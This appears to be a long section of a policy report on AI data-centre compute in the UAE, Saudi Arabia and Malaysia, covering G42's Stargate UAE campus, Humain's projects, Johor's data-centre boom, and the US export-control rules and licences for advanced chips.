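It is harder to tell how complete the break was. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, told Congress in February 2026 that, to the best of his knowledge, G42 had severed its Chinese ties. In August, Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) still mentioned G42's reported ties to Huawei as a possible reason for caution at the State Department. G42's promises also did not bind the rest of the country. Huawei and Alibaba Cloud had a presence in the UAE in 2025, according to KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*.

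### The May 2025 agreement

On 15 May 2025, two days after BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, the American and Emirati presidents unveiled the campus in Abu Dhabi. It was the main project under a new agreement between their governments, the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a 10-square-mile site, powered by nuclear, solar and gas, that G42 would build and then operate with American companies. The department expected American hyperscalers to use the site to serve customers within 2,000 miles, an area with nearly half the world's population.

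*UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) reports that at full capacity the campus could use as much electricity as a quarter of the UAE's current demand, so even the UAE would have to find a great deal of additional power. Just Security estimates that connecting a 100-megawatt data centre took about 22 months in the UAE before the war with Iran, compared with about two years in the United States, and a wartime delay of six months would more than cancel that lead. If the campus adds to the compute available to American companies, the main reason will be Emirati power and money that they could not have had at home.

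The figures for chips come from press reports. Two days before the unveiling, Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein (2025), in *U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips*, reported that G42 might buy the equivalent of 1 million to 1.5 million H100s over the life of the deal. Invezz's *US considers deal to let UAE import over a million advanced Nvidia* (2025) puts G42's share of all the chips at a fifth, which would leave four-fifths, presumably for American operators. TNW gives a limit of 500,000 chips a year for the whole partnership:

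500,000 × 20% = 100,000 chips a year for G42

500,000 × 80% = 400,000 chips a year for everyone else

These numbers are consistent. G42 had asked for 100,000 chips a year, according to Just Security. If each chip does the work of about 2.5 H100s, as a B300 does, G42 would need four to six years to reach the total that Hawkins and colleagues reported.

### Stargate UAE and the first licences

The first part of the campus is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster named after OpenAI's programme of very large American data centres. G42 is building it for OpenAI, with Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and Japan's SoftBank as partners. G42 said that it would pay for the buildings and that OpenAI and Oracle would operate the site, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE*. When the companies announced the project in May 2025, they had settled plans for only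 the first 200 megawatts. G42 was in talks with other American hyperscalers in October 2025 about the 4 gigawatts beyond Stargate, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *From Oil to AI*.

Washington approved chips for American companies first. In October 2025 it cleared billions of dollars in sales to companies such as Oracle for use in the UAE, while G42's own applications were stalled in negotiations with the Commerce Department, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*. On 19 November 2025 Washington approved up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or their equivalent for G42, and the same allowance for Saudi Arabia's Humain (Soliman, 2026, *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*).

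Just Security estimates that 35,000 of these chips would fill a 100-megawatt data centre, or half of Stargate's first phase. An earlier estimate in The New Arab's *'Stargate UAE' AI datacenter to begin operation in 2026* put the first phase at 100,000 chips, in which case G42's licence covered about a third. In January 2026 G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said the first deliveries would bring the initial 200 megawatts online. That would have required chips beyond those covered by G42's licence, supplied under Oracle's licences or later approvals.

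### What is running in December 2026

The completion date for the first phase has become less definite. In December 2025 the head of Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund that has invested in G42, promised the first 200 megawatts for the third quarter of 2026, according to The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025). In September 2026 a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), described this capacity as still due by the end of the year.

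Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, an entry updated on 23 November 2026, lists the site as under construction. That label covers the whole one-gigawatt site, so some machines in the first building may already be running. Epoch AI's undated satellite analysis found two partly built buildings and no clear evidence of work on others.

| Part of the project | Planned or approved size | Status in early December 2026 |
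|---|---|---|
| Whole campus | 5 gigawatts | Planned; layout under revision |
| Stargate UAE | 1 gigawatt | Under construction; Epoch AI projects full capacity in early 2028 |
| Stargate's first phase | 200 megawatts | Due in 2026; no public confirmation that it is running |
| G42's first chip licence | 35,000 GB300s or equivalent | "First batch" delivered before July 2026; number undisclosed |

Emirati officials are reconsidering the layout of the campus after Iranian attacks on Gulf data centres. Reuters' sources expect the first phase to continue on its present site and the rest to be spread around the country. G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned.

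G42 has some working compute. Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the State Department described the company's "Regulated Technology Environment", a secured system for American chips, as already operational. Neither government has given a chip count for it, so no one outside can calculate how the UAE's working compute divides between G42 and American companies. The one-to-four ratio is the split the governments discussed in 2025.

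### What the UAE promised in return

Soon after the May 2025 announcements, Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* found that much about the agreements remained undisclosed. Later statements have provided some of the missing details.

OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* pairs the Abu Dhabi cluster with Emirati investment in Stargate sites in the United States. The UAE agreed to reciprocal investments before the first licences were approved in October 2025, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Semafor, but the amount is not public. The UAE has separately pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the American economy, which covers much more than data centres. Just Security, also relying on press reports, says the Commerce Department pressed the UAE to make good on its pledges before authorising sales.

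The Commerce Department confirmed that G42's November 2025 approval depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to Bloomberg Government's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025). The department's public statement does not include the requirements.

Another measure is a "common operating picture", a monitoring system that would let American officials check whether anyone was using G42's clusters in breach of export rules. Official and company accounts disagree about its progress. G42's press release of November 2025, carried in AAP's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*, refers to a common operating picture that the two sides had already developed. Helberg told Congress in February 2026 that G42 had agreed to build one. In April the State Department said that G42 and its American partners were "exploring" one. Since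 the most recent account is also the most cautious, it would be unwise to assume that Washington could monitor the clusters when it relaxed the rules in July.

The Commerce Department's May 2025 announcement commits the US and UAE governments to stronger checks on customers and describes the campus's compute as "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers". Read literally, this would keep a Chinese developer from leasing a building on the campus, but it leaves open whether the developer could rent computing power from an approved cloud provider. According to Just Security, G42's licences contained specific limits on remote access from China, but the wording of those limits is not public.

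The evidence on Chinese equipment and partnerships comes mainly from press reports and officials' remarks. Reuters reports that the UAE agreed in 2025 to cut its AI ties with China in return for American chips. TNW describes the removal of Huawei equipment from G42 as part of the 2024 deal, which Microsoft said rested on a binding agreement with the US and UAE governments. It is unclear how the 2025 commitment applies to Emirati companies other than G42.

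### The July 2026 rule

BIS replaced part of this arrangement with a regulation published in the Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, which took effect on 10 July 2026. In it, BIS cites the UAE's support in the war with Iran, its investments in the United States and its own export controls.

BIS first removed the UAE from groups D:4 and D:3, the second of which concerns chemical and biological weapons, and then added it to the favoured group A:5. Under the enforcement policy at the time, the move alone would have let almost any locally owned Emirati company buy chips without a licence, as an Indian company could.

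But BIS kept the requirement for the UAE by name. Sellers still needed a licence to send advanced chips there unless the final recipient and all end users were on a new list of approved entities. BIS wrote the UAE into the regulation for the weaker category of controlled chips and announced that, for the most powerful chips, it would keep enforcing the Diffusion Rule's worldwide requirement on exports to the UAE.

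In July 2026, a bank in Dubai that wanted 500 of Nvidia's best chips therefore still needed a licence, while a bank in Mumbai did not, although the UAE and India were both in A:5 by then.

| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced chips without a licence? | Access to other sensitive goods under the new exception? | Expiry date in the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
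| G42 and Core42 | Yes | No | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |
| All other companies, including state-owned ones | No | No | Not applicable |

The exception in the third column is Strategic Trade Authorization, which allows exports of certain military, space and industrial goods without individual licences. For a data centre, it matters mainly because it covers security equipment such as thermal cameras.

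The list sets no limit on quantity. At the power use per chip in Humain's plan, Stargate UAE would need about 300,000 Vera Rubin chips to fill a gigawatt. Under the earlier limits, at 100,000 chips a year, G42 would have taken three years to buy them. From July 2026 it could order them all at once, if Nvidia had them to sell. BIS describes the rule as consistent with the May 2025 agreement, so the two governments may still observe the earlier limits informally.

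Approval does not override the separate rules on forbidden uses and users, so G42 still could not lawfully pass chips to a company on the Entity List. Other companies can ask to join the list of approved companies. The Commerce Secretary must decide within 30 days, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The rule does not mention the Defense Department in this process.

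### The deadline for G42 and Core42

The approval of G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027, 270 days after the rule took effect, unless BIS gives notice otherwise. BIS says that if the two "fail to become U.S. companies" by then, they will have to apply for approval like anyone else. They could keep access if BIS approved the application or granted ordinary licences, but they would lose the certainty that a company needs before it commits tens of billions of dollars to buildings.

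The rule does not define "US company". G42 could try to become one by setting up a headquarters in the United States, incorporating a new parent there or selling most of its shares to Americans. If BIS applied the parent-company test it uses for Chinese buyers, an American subsidiary under an Emirati parent would not qualify. Selling a majority of the shares would probably satisfy any definition, but Sheikh Tahnoun could then lose control of the company at the centre of the UAE's AI strategy.

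According to Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026), the Wall Street Journal reported in July 2026 that G42 was considering selling some shares to American investors. Just Security mentions a reported Emirati promise that Americans would own most of the company. By September, Bloomberg's sources described exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, with a new entity in the United States as another option. According to TNW's account of that report, G42 had made no final decision and would not comment. Neither G42 nor Core42 appears to have announced a sale or a move by early December, four months before the deadline. American investment alone has evidently not been enough, since Microsoft and the American private equity firm Silver Lake already own parts of G42.

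### The favourable review for MGX

MGX, a state-backed Abu Dhabi company that invests in AI, is not on the approved list, so it still needs a licence for each sale, and BIS could attach security conditions to each licence. In the explanation accompanying the rule, BIS says it "intends to favorably review" licence applications involving MGX for semiconductors and servers bound for the UAE. The statement sets no quantity limit or deadline, and unlike the approval for G42, it does not depend on MGX becoming American.

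MGX also invested $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, paying in USD1, a digital token tied to the dollar, known as a stablecoin (*Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX*, 2026). USD1 is issued by World Liberty Financial, a company affiliated with the Trump family. A stablecoin's issuer can normally earn interest on the money that backs its tokens, so the payment could have been worth a good deal to World Liberty. Senator Elizabeth Warren condemned the July rule and called for the Commerce Secretary to testify about it.

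### The objections and the replies

Critics worry mainly that Chinese developers will rent the chips. *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (Mattone, 2026) reports this concern about G42's capacity, and Just Security explains how such rentals could happen. The limits on Chinese remote access were conditions of G42's export licences. Once G42 no longer needed licences for new chips, BIS could no longer attach such conditions to them. The requirement that all end users be on the approved list would not necessarily prevent rentals, since a customer who only rents time on the chips does not usually count as an end user.

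Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, called some of the commentary inaccurate and argued that the UAE's new status would strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). G42 has a good reason to be careful until April 2027 because a scandal over a Chinese customer could prevent the renewal. Just Security does not report that G42 has such a customer. But the critics were right about the legal gap in July 2026, because G42's commercial interest and the customer checks promised in 2025 are weaker protections than an enforceable licence condition. The November 2026 rule on remote access later changed the legal position.

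Smuggling is a separate danger. A source told Reuters in early 2025 that organised smugglers had moved AI chips to China from the UAE, Malaysia and Singapore, according to KSL. Small traders are a more likely smuggling route than a closely watched campus, and BIS kept the licence requirement for them.

Another objection concerns motive. Besides the USD1 payment, a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoun bought 49% of World Liberty shortly before Trump returned to office, a stake that Just Security values at half a billion dollars. Minority staff of the Senate Banking Committee count at least ten later policy actions that benefited the UAE, and raise the possibility of a "pay to play" scheme. When Democrats raised the purchase in February 2026, Helberg rejected the implication. He said their argument assumed the UAE had obtained technology it could not otherwise have had, whereas the administration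 wanted to export AI chips anyway. TNW notes that no one involved has been found to have acted improperly.

The order of events doesn't settle the matter. The administration also approved chips for Saudi Arabia, and the UAE's support in the war gave Washington a separate reason to reward it. But the suspicion makes the UAE's access less secure, because a later administration could rewrite the approved list as quickly as this one created it.

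A third group of critics would object to the campus even if no Chinese company ever used it. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that AI infrastructure will shape the balance of power and that democracies have little time to pull ahead. A huge campus in the UAE fits poorly with that aim because the country is a monarchy, and the president's brother oversees national security and controls its main AI company.

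One reply is that the campus is small on a world scale. Epoch AI projects that Stargate UAE will have about 2 million H100-equivalents in early 2028. If the world's stock of 15 million in January 2026 continues to grow 3.3-fold a year:

15 million × 3.3 × 3.3 ≈ 163 million

2 million ÷ 163 million ≈ 1.2%

Even if all 5 gigawatts opened at that time with the same chips, which no one expects, the campus would have about 6% of world compute, and American companies would operate much of it. This is a good answer to objections about the UAE's share, but a less convincing one to objections about what the Emirati state could do with its own chips. The July rule gives government agencies, including the armed forces, licence-free access with no expiry date, which they would keep even if Americans bought G42.

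### Who controls the compute

The five tests give different results for Stargate UAE and for the chips that G42 keeps for its own cloud business.

| Test | Stargate UAE | G42's own cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Where are the chips? | Abu Dhabi | The UAE |
| Who owns them? | Probably G42 | G42 |
| Who operates them? | OpenAI and Oracle, once it opens | G42 and Core42 |
| Who uses them? | OpenAI and its customers | Customers that G42 accepts |
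| Who can cut them off? | OpenAI, Oracle or the UAE; Washington through the American companies | G42 or the UAE; Washington mainly through future chip supplies |

Stargate UAE would mostly count towards the American side in the two-bloc model, even though an Emirati company probably owns the chips. Epoch AI lists OpenAI as the user, and G42 has said American companies will run the site. The 2025 split of chips between G42 and everyone else may understate the American share of use, because some of G42's fifth could go into a cluster it is building for OpenAI.

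OpenAI may not be free to use all of that capacity for research, however. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said that the completed cluster could connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models. If OpenAI commits to providing that access, part of the cluster will serve Emirati users, and OpenAI would have to break or renegotiate its commitments to use those chips for anything else.

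G42's own cloud is closer to neutral. Its chips could serve an American laboratory, an Emirati ministry or a European company, and before November 2026 the published rules left some room for a Chinese customer. Washington's power over this part of the UAE's compute comes mostly from G42's need for more chips. That power is strong while the company is expanding, but it would do little to redirect machines already installed. If G42 becomes an American company by April 2027, US courts and regulators will have direct authority over it, but the data centres will still be in the UAE, and the UAE's government will be able to cut off their electricity.

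## Saudi Arabia: Humain and its American suppliers

Saudi Arabia's state-owned company Humain buys American chips, operates them itself and looks for customers to rent them. By contrast, American companies will run Stargate UAE and use most of its computing power. Humain had AI systems in commercial use by September 2026, but they were small compared with its plans. The United States still requires a licence for each sale of advanced chips to Saudi Arabia.

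### Owners and announcements

The Public Investment Fund (PIF), Saudi Arabia's $900 billion sovereign wealth fund, set up Humain in May 2025. The company builds data centres, rents out computing power and develops AI models, including the Arabic-language ALLaM. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs it, according to the Milken Institute. Its chief executive, Tareq Amin, previously ran the digital subsidiary of Aramco, the state oil company.

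On 1 November 2026 Aramco completed its purchase of 49% of Humain, leaving PIF with 51%. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) puts Aramco's cash contribution for the year at about $2.6 billion. The sale gave Humain more money, but it is still a state company because the Saudi state controls both shareholders.

Humain announced its main American partnerships in May 2025, when President Trump visited Riyadh, and in November, when the crown prince visited Washington. In May, Nvidia described a plan for up to 500 megawatts over five years, starting with 18,000 GB300 chips. Amazon and Humain said they would invest more than $5 billion in AI infrastructure and services in the kingdom. Amazon was also preparing a Saudi cloud project, which *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* (Combs, 2026) described as ready to launch that year.

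The November plans were larger. AMD (2025) announced a joint venture with Cisco and Humain to build up to 1 gigawatt by 2030, starting with 100 megawatts. Humain and Elon Musk's company xAI planned several data centres together, including one of 500 megawatts, according to a Reuters report carried by KFGO. Humain also announced a three-year plan involving up to 600,000 Nvidia chips or other Nvidia equipment, but this covered sites in the United States as well as Saudi Arabia, according to EconoTimes. The plans may overlap, so adding them together would probably overstate the total.

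### The first licence

Humain received a licence for up to 35,000 GB300s or their equivalent on 19 November 2025, the day it announced the 600,000-chip plan. The plan covered about 17 times as many chips as the licence allowed.

The US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* set security and reporting requirements for Humain, as it did for G42, and assigned BIS to monitor compliance. It added that BIS was "engaging with the companies regarding these requirements", which suggests that some details were still under discussion. Hawkins's *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain* reports that the approval came under a wider US–Saudi agreement with terms against diverting technology to hostile countries. Hawkins's sources would not describe the specific conditions on the chips, so outsiders don't know whether Humain must identify its customers to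 BIS or refuse Chinese ones.

Humain's plans for 2026 and 2027 already appear to exceed the licence. Amin expected to install 13,000 AMD chips in 2026, and Humain's October 2026 plan adds about 27,000 from Nvidia:

13,000 AMD MI355X + 6,000 Nvidia B300 + 21,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin = 40,000 chips

An MI355X has about the same processing performance as a GB300, and a Vera Rubin chip has considerably more, so together these chips come to well over 35,000 GB300-equivalents. Some of them still need approval, unless Humain has received later licences that neither side announced. Its American customer may also obtain a licence for its own share.

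### What has been delivered

In August 2025 Amin expected data centres in Riyadh and Dammam to open in the second quarter of 2026 with up to 100 megawatts each, according to Reuters' *Saudi's Humain to launch data centers with US chips in early 2026* (2025). A supplier first confirmed a large system slightly later, on 31 August 2026, when AMD (2026) announced that its MI355X chips were running in Saudi Arabia and serving Humain's customers there and abroad.

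AMD did not give the size of the system. Middle East AI News reports that AMD's chief executive called it the company's largest inference cluster outside the United States, and that Amin gave 13,000 as the number of AMD chips due by the end of the year. An MI355X draws about as much power as a B300, so the 2.3 kilowatts per chip in Humain's own B300 plan gives a rough conversion:

13,000 chips × 2.3 kilowatts ≈ 30 megawatts

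That is about a third of the joint venture's planned first phase. The three companies expect to start installing up to 250 megawatts more in 2027.

Humain also runs a cloud service on Nvidia's B300s, though the number of chips is not public. TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin's Humain flexes its AI muscle* reports that Saudi government bodies and businesses were already using the service when Humain launched it at a Riyadh trade fair, where AMD also made its announcement. The 6,000 B300s planned for the last quarter of 2026 therefore seem to expand this service.

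Plans for Oxagon, an industrial zone in the Neom development on the Red Sea, have been scaled back as well as delayed. In February 2025 the developer DataVolt agreed to build a 1.5-gigawatt first phase there by 2028. By September 2026 Humain had joined the project and construction had begun, but the companies expected only 100 megawatts in 2028, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain's first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026) gives a slightly earlier start, in phases from the last quarter of 2027.

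| Project | Earlier plan | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Riyadh and Dammam | Up to 100 megawatts each by mid-2026 | No confirmed capacity for either site |
| AMD and Cisco | 100 megawatts, with operations beginning in 2026 | AMD system running; about 30 megawatts if all 13,000 chips arrive |
| Nvidia | 18,000 GB300s as a first step | B300 cloud running, size undisclosed; 6,000 B300s due to start arriving |
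| Oxagon | 1.5 gigawatts by 2028 | First 100 megawatts under construction |

Other projects are at an earlier stage. In September 2026 a contractor won infrastructure work for a planned 6-gigawatt Humain campus, according to MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026). Three weeks later Humain was still seeking a builder for a 100-megawatt data centre in Riyadh, with an option to double its capacity, MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) reports.

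Humain's overall target is uncertain. *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026) gives it as 1.9 gigawatts by 2030 and more than 6 gigawatts by 2034. Two months later, *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (Arab News, 2026) put the 2030 target at 3 gigawatts. Humain may have raised its target, or the two figures may count different things. In early 2026, all the data centres in Saudi Arabia, including those for ordinary computing, had 467 megawatts of capacity. Humain would have to build about four times that in under five years to meet even the lower target.

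### The chip loan and the grid loan

Humain's borrowing suggests that it expects to build grid capacity before it buys most of the chips that would use it. On 8 November 2026 it signed two loan agreements with the National Infrastructure Fund, a Saudi state lender. One provides up to $293 million to buy and install about 25 megawatts of chips. The other provides up to $373 million for substations, transmission lines and grid connections that could eventually supply 1 gigawatt of computing equipment. Neither side has disclosed how much Humain has drawn.

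The grid would have 40 times the capacity of the chips in the first loan. This overstates how far Humain is behind, because it is paying for other chips separately. If every AMD chip expected in 2026 and every Nvidia chip in the October plan arrived, they would use about 114 megawatts, or 11% of the gigawatt. (Some of these chips may be at other sites, or may be the ones that the loan pays for.)

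It makes sense to build the grid first. Substations and power lines take years, while a chip bought before its building has power loses value in storage. Nexithon Technologies, which publishes analysis for investors, interprets the loans as a bet that electricity connections will become scarcer than chips. They also allow Humain to postpone the more expensive purchase until it has customers and licences. At the chip loan's rate, filling the rest of the gigawatt would cost:

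$293 million ÷ 25 megawatts ≈ $11.7 million per megawatt

$11.7 million × 975 megawatts ≈ $11.4 billion

This is more than four times Aramco's cash contribution for 2026, and the cost could be higher if the loan covers only part of the chips' price. A gigawatt of grid capacity in a Saudi announcement should therefore not be counted as compute, though it shortens the wait for a data centre once someone has paid for the chips.

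PIF is also less willing to pay for everything because it wants its companies to depend less on state money, according to an adviser quoted by Hancock. Humain is seeking $2.5 billion from outside investors for data centres and hopes to list its shares in Saudi Arabia and New York by 2029. By then Humain will have spent only part of what it needs to spend, so new investors would have to finance much of the construction.

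### Why Saudi Arabia still needs licences

In December 2026 a seller still needs a US licence to send advanced AI chips to Saudi Arabia. The kingdom was in country group D:4 in 2023, and by September 2026 it had not received the UAE's A:5 status. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the November 2026 rule restored the licence requirement for D:4 countries in the regulations themselves.

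American companies building in the kingdom appear to need licences too. The same rule introduced licence requirements for Malaysia and four other countries but exempted companies headquartered in the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes the exemption only for those five countries. An American cloud company may therefore find it easier to import chips into Malaysia than into Saudi Arabia.

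The UAE, by contrast, has had a list of buyers that need no licence since July 2026. BIS cited the UAE's help against Iran, its investments in the United States and its position as the largest American trading partner in the Middle East, according to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026). BIS did not explain why Saudi Arabia received no similar treatment. The UAE's membership of Pax Silica and G42's partnership with Microsoft could also have contributed to the decision.

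Humain's ownership may matter in future. Soliman argued in an interview with Hancock that Humain was bringing in outside investors partly to prepare for an arrangement like G42's. If so, the sale to Aramco did not help, because it left the whole company in Saudi state hands while G42 was discussing selling a majority stake to Americans. A New York listing could bring in American shareholders, but not before G42's deadline in April 2027, and PIF has shown no sign of giving up control.

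### Chinese technology in the kingdom

While Humain was waiting for its first licence, Amin promised never to buy equipment from Huawei. He told Bloomberg this was one of several guarantees Humain had given American officials (*Saudi AI Chief Vows to Avoid Huawei Tech*, 2025). The promise covers only Humain's own purchases, not renting compute to Chinese customers or running Chinese models, and it does not bind other Saudi companies.

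Those companies have extensive dealings with China:

- **Cloud services:** Alibaba Cloud has operated in Riyadh since 2022 through a joint venture whose partners include the Saudi telecoms company stc. Huawei opened its own group of cloud data centres there in 2023.
- **Telecoms equipment:** Huawei has supplied 5G equipment to Saudi mobile networks, including stc's.
- **AI models:** Aramco's venture capital arm, Prosperity7, reportedly invested in the Chinese developer Zhipu in 2024, before the United States put Zhipu on the Entity List. In 2025 Aramco was running a model from another Chinese developer, DeepSeek, in its own data centre.

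Some of these arrangements may have changed since. The last group became more relevant to Humain when Aramco bought almost half of the company. Hawkins reports that some Trump administration officials worried in 2025 that the Gulf states' ties to Beijing could let China's military benefit from American chips or AI systems.

The ties do not all carry the same risk. Huawei equipment in a phone network could expose data to spying, but it doesn't let a Chinese laboratory use Humain's chips. A Saudi company that runs DeepSeek's model on American chips is using the compute for its own work, although DeepSeek may gain influence from it. AMD describes Humain's platform as built on open models, and many of the best are Chinese, so some of Humain's customers probably run Chinese models. A Chinese developer that rented Humain's chips to train a model would add directly to China's compute, but none of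 the customers Humain has named is Chinese.

### Who pays for the chips, and who could cut them off

Humain is a Saudi company that runs its own cloud in Saudi Arabia and probably owns most of the chips in it. Location, ownership and operation therefore don't place the compute in either bloc, so judging whether it adds to the American side requires looking at the customers.

| Customer | Capacity | Status in early December 2026 |
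|---|---|---|
| Saudi government bodies and businesses | Undisclosed | Using Humain's Nvidia cloud |
| Adobe, an American software company | Undisclosed | Chosen as the first global software company to move AI work to Humain |
| Unnamed American customer | 50 megawatts | Due in June 2027, subject to a final agreement |
| Nebius, a Dutch cloud company | Up to 50 megawatts | Preliminary agreement; late 2027 at the earliest |

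Saudi users are the main confirmed customers of the working Nvidia system, so it is mostly neutral in the US–China contest. AMD mentions customers abroad but does not name them. Adobe plans to use Qualcomm chips at Humain to caption data for its regional business, which would be use by an American company but has little to do with frontier research.

The October 2026 plan would change the balance if Humain completes it. Of its 84 megawatts, 50 (about 60%) are for the unnamed American customer, enough for about 15,000 of the Vera Rubin chips. The importance of this capacity in a takeoff would depend on whether the customer is an AI laboratory or, for example, a bank. Humain's own cloud would get the other 20 megawatts of Vera Rubin chips and probably the 14 megawatts of B300s.

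Nebius has agreed in principle to take half of the first 100 megawatts at Oxagon, according to Telecompaper's *Nebius signs up for Humain, DataVolt project at Oxagon mega campus*. Nebius is a Dutch company that rents its capacity to others, so the agreement does not establish whether the chips would be used by, for example, an American laboratory, a European manufacturer or a Saudi ministry.

Humain may also finance some of its own customers. It plans a venture capital fund of at least $10 billion that will invest only in companies that agree to do part of their computing in Saudi data centres or to employ people in the kingdom. An American start-up that accepted the money would still add to American use of the chips, but a contract won this way is weak evidence that other customers would choose Saudi Arabia at the market price.

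Soliman argues that the United States should expand its total compute through partnerships in the Gulf. That argument applies best to the 50 megawatts for the American customer. An American laboratory that suddenly wanted more capacity would need Humain's agreement to use the rest, and Humain might have to break contracts with Saudi ministries to provide it.

Humain and the Saudi government could each cut off a customer. Washington's main power, as with G42's own cloud, is its control over future shipments. That power is stronger in Humain's case because BIS can attach new conditions to each licence. Humain depends on those shipments for most of its planned capacity, so it has a strong reason to keep its promises to Washington while it is still building.

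## Malaysia and its neighbours: data centres rented by Chinese companies

Chinese companies are an important source of demand for AI data centres in Malaysia, whereas Humain has named no Chinese customers. Until November 2026 they could rent American chips in Malaysia that they could not buy for use in China. American cloud companies are also building data centres in the country, many of them in Johor, the southern state where Chinese companies also rent capacity. The government has no state-backed company like G42 or Humain in these projects, so private companies decide most of what gets built and who rents it.

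### Why the data centres went to Johor

Johor lies across a narrow strait from Singapore, and its data-centre industry grew out of Singapore's shortages. Singapore is Southeast Asia's digital hub, but it has little land and imports both water and power. By 2019 data centres were using 7% of its electricity, and the government halted construction of new ones, according to Fortune (2025). The moratorium lasted until January 2022. Two years later Singapore offered developers just 300 megawatts of additional capacity in the near term, according to a Reuters report in The Star, *Malaysia reins in data centre growth, complicating China's AI chip access* (2025).

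Johor had resources for data centres that Singapore lacked. *Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026), a study by the regional economic research office AMRO, finds that Malaysia has the cheapest electricity among five large Southeast Asian economies, plentiful water and a low risk of earthquakes. Data centres in Johor are also close enough to Singapore to use its undersea cables with very little delay and to bring in its engineers for repairs. Johor's data-centre capacity grew from almost nothing in 2020 to just under 400 megawatts in 2024, about 80% of Malaysia's total.

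AMRO also gives a political reason, saying that investors from both the United States and China can treat Malaysia as neutral ground as the two countries separate their technology industries. Another Reuters report, *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (AsiaOne, 2026), puts Johor's gain from the Singapore moratorium at $35 billion and lists Amazon, Microsoft, Tencent and Alibaba among the investors.

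Johor now faces some of the same shortages. By December 2024, data-centre developers in Malaysia had applied for more than 11,000 megawatts of electricity, about 40% of the peninsula's generating capacity. Johor rejected around 30% of applications received between June and October 2024, mostly because the applicants had not shown that they would use water and power sustainably. In late 2025 it banned two categories of data centre that need very large amounts of water. Residents of southern Johor protested against a data-centre complex in February 2026, and a property analyst told Reuters that investors were making more enquiries about Thailand.

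### Approved, connected and running

Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 4 November 2026 that the country had 117 data centres with a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts (Mustaffa 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*). That is nearly nine-tenths of the peninsula's 27,000 megawatts of generating capacity, so the present grid could not run them all at full demand. Many are not yet built; Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) describes the 117 as approved projects, some operating and others under construction.

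Figures from earlier in the process are much smaller. TechNode Global reports how many projects had signed contracts with the electricity company Tenaga Nasional and how many the company was already supplying. AMRO estimates how much capacity was operating.

| Stage | Date | Projects | Megawatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | November 2026 | 117 | 23,500 (maximum demand) |
| Electricity contract signed | September 2025 | 49 | 7,100 (maximum demand) |
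| Receiving electricity | September 2025 | 29 | 3,800 (maximum demand) |
| Operating capacity | End of 2025 | Not given | 860–1,000 |

Maximum demand is the most power a site may draw. Developers reserve it for buildings they will add later, which helps explain why the connected sites' maximum demand was about four times the country's operating capacity. AMRO projects 3 to 4 gigawatts of operating capacity by 2029, which would still be only an eighth to a sixth of what the minister's figure suggests.

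No published national total separates AI chips from ordinary servers, but Malaysia's data centre power capacity gives an upper limit. If the whole gigawatt operating at the end of 2025 had powered B300s, at the 2.3 kilowatts per chip in Humain's plan, it would have run about 430,000 of them. That would have been equivalent to roughly 1.1 million H100s, or 7% of the world's stock in January 2026. The real share was probably far lower, because data centres in Malaysia also run social media, online shopping and other cloud services that need few AI chips.

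Investment figures also describe approvals. In the first nine months of 2026 the Malaysian authorities approved 86 data-centre and cloud projects worth RM123.5 billion (about $30 billion), which was 35.2% of all approved investment. BusinessToday's *Malaysia’s Approved Investment Up 11% To RM218 Billion, 99,030 Jobs Created* (2026) gives RM95.8 billion for the first half of the year, which leaves the following for the third quarter:

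RM123.5 billion − RM95.8 billion = RM27.7 billion

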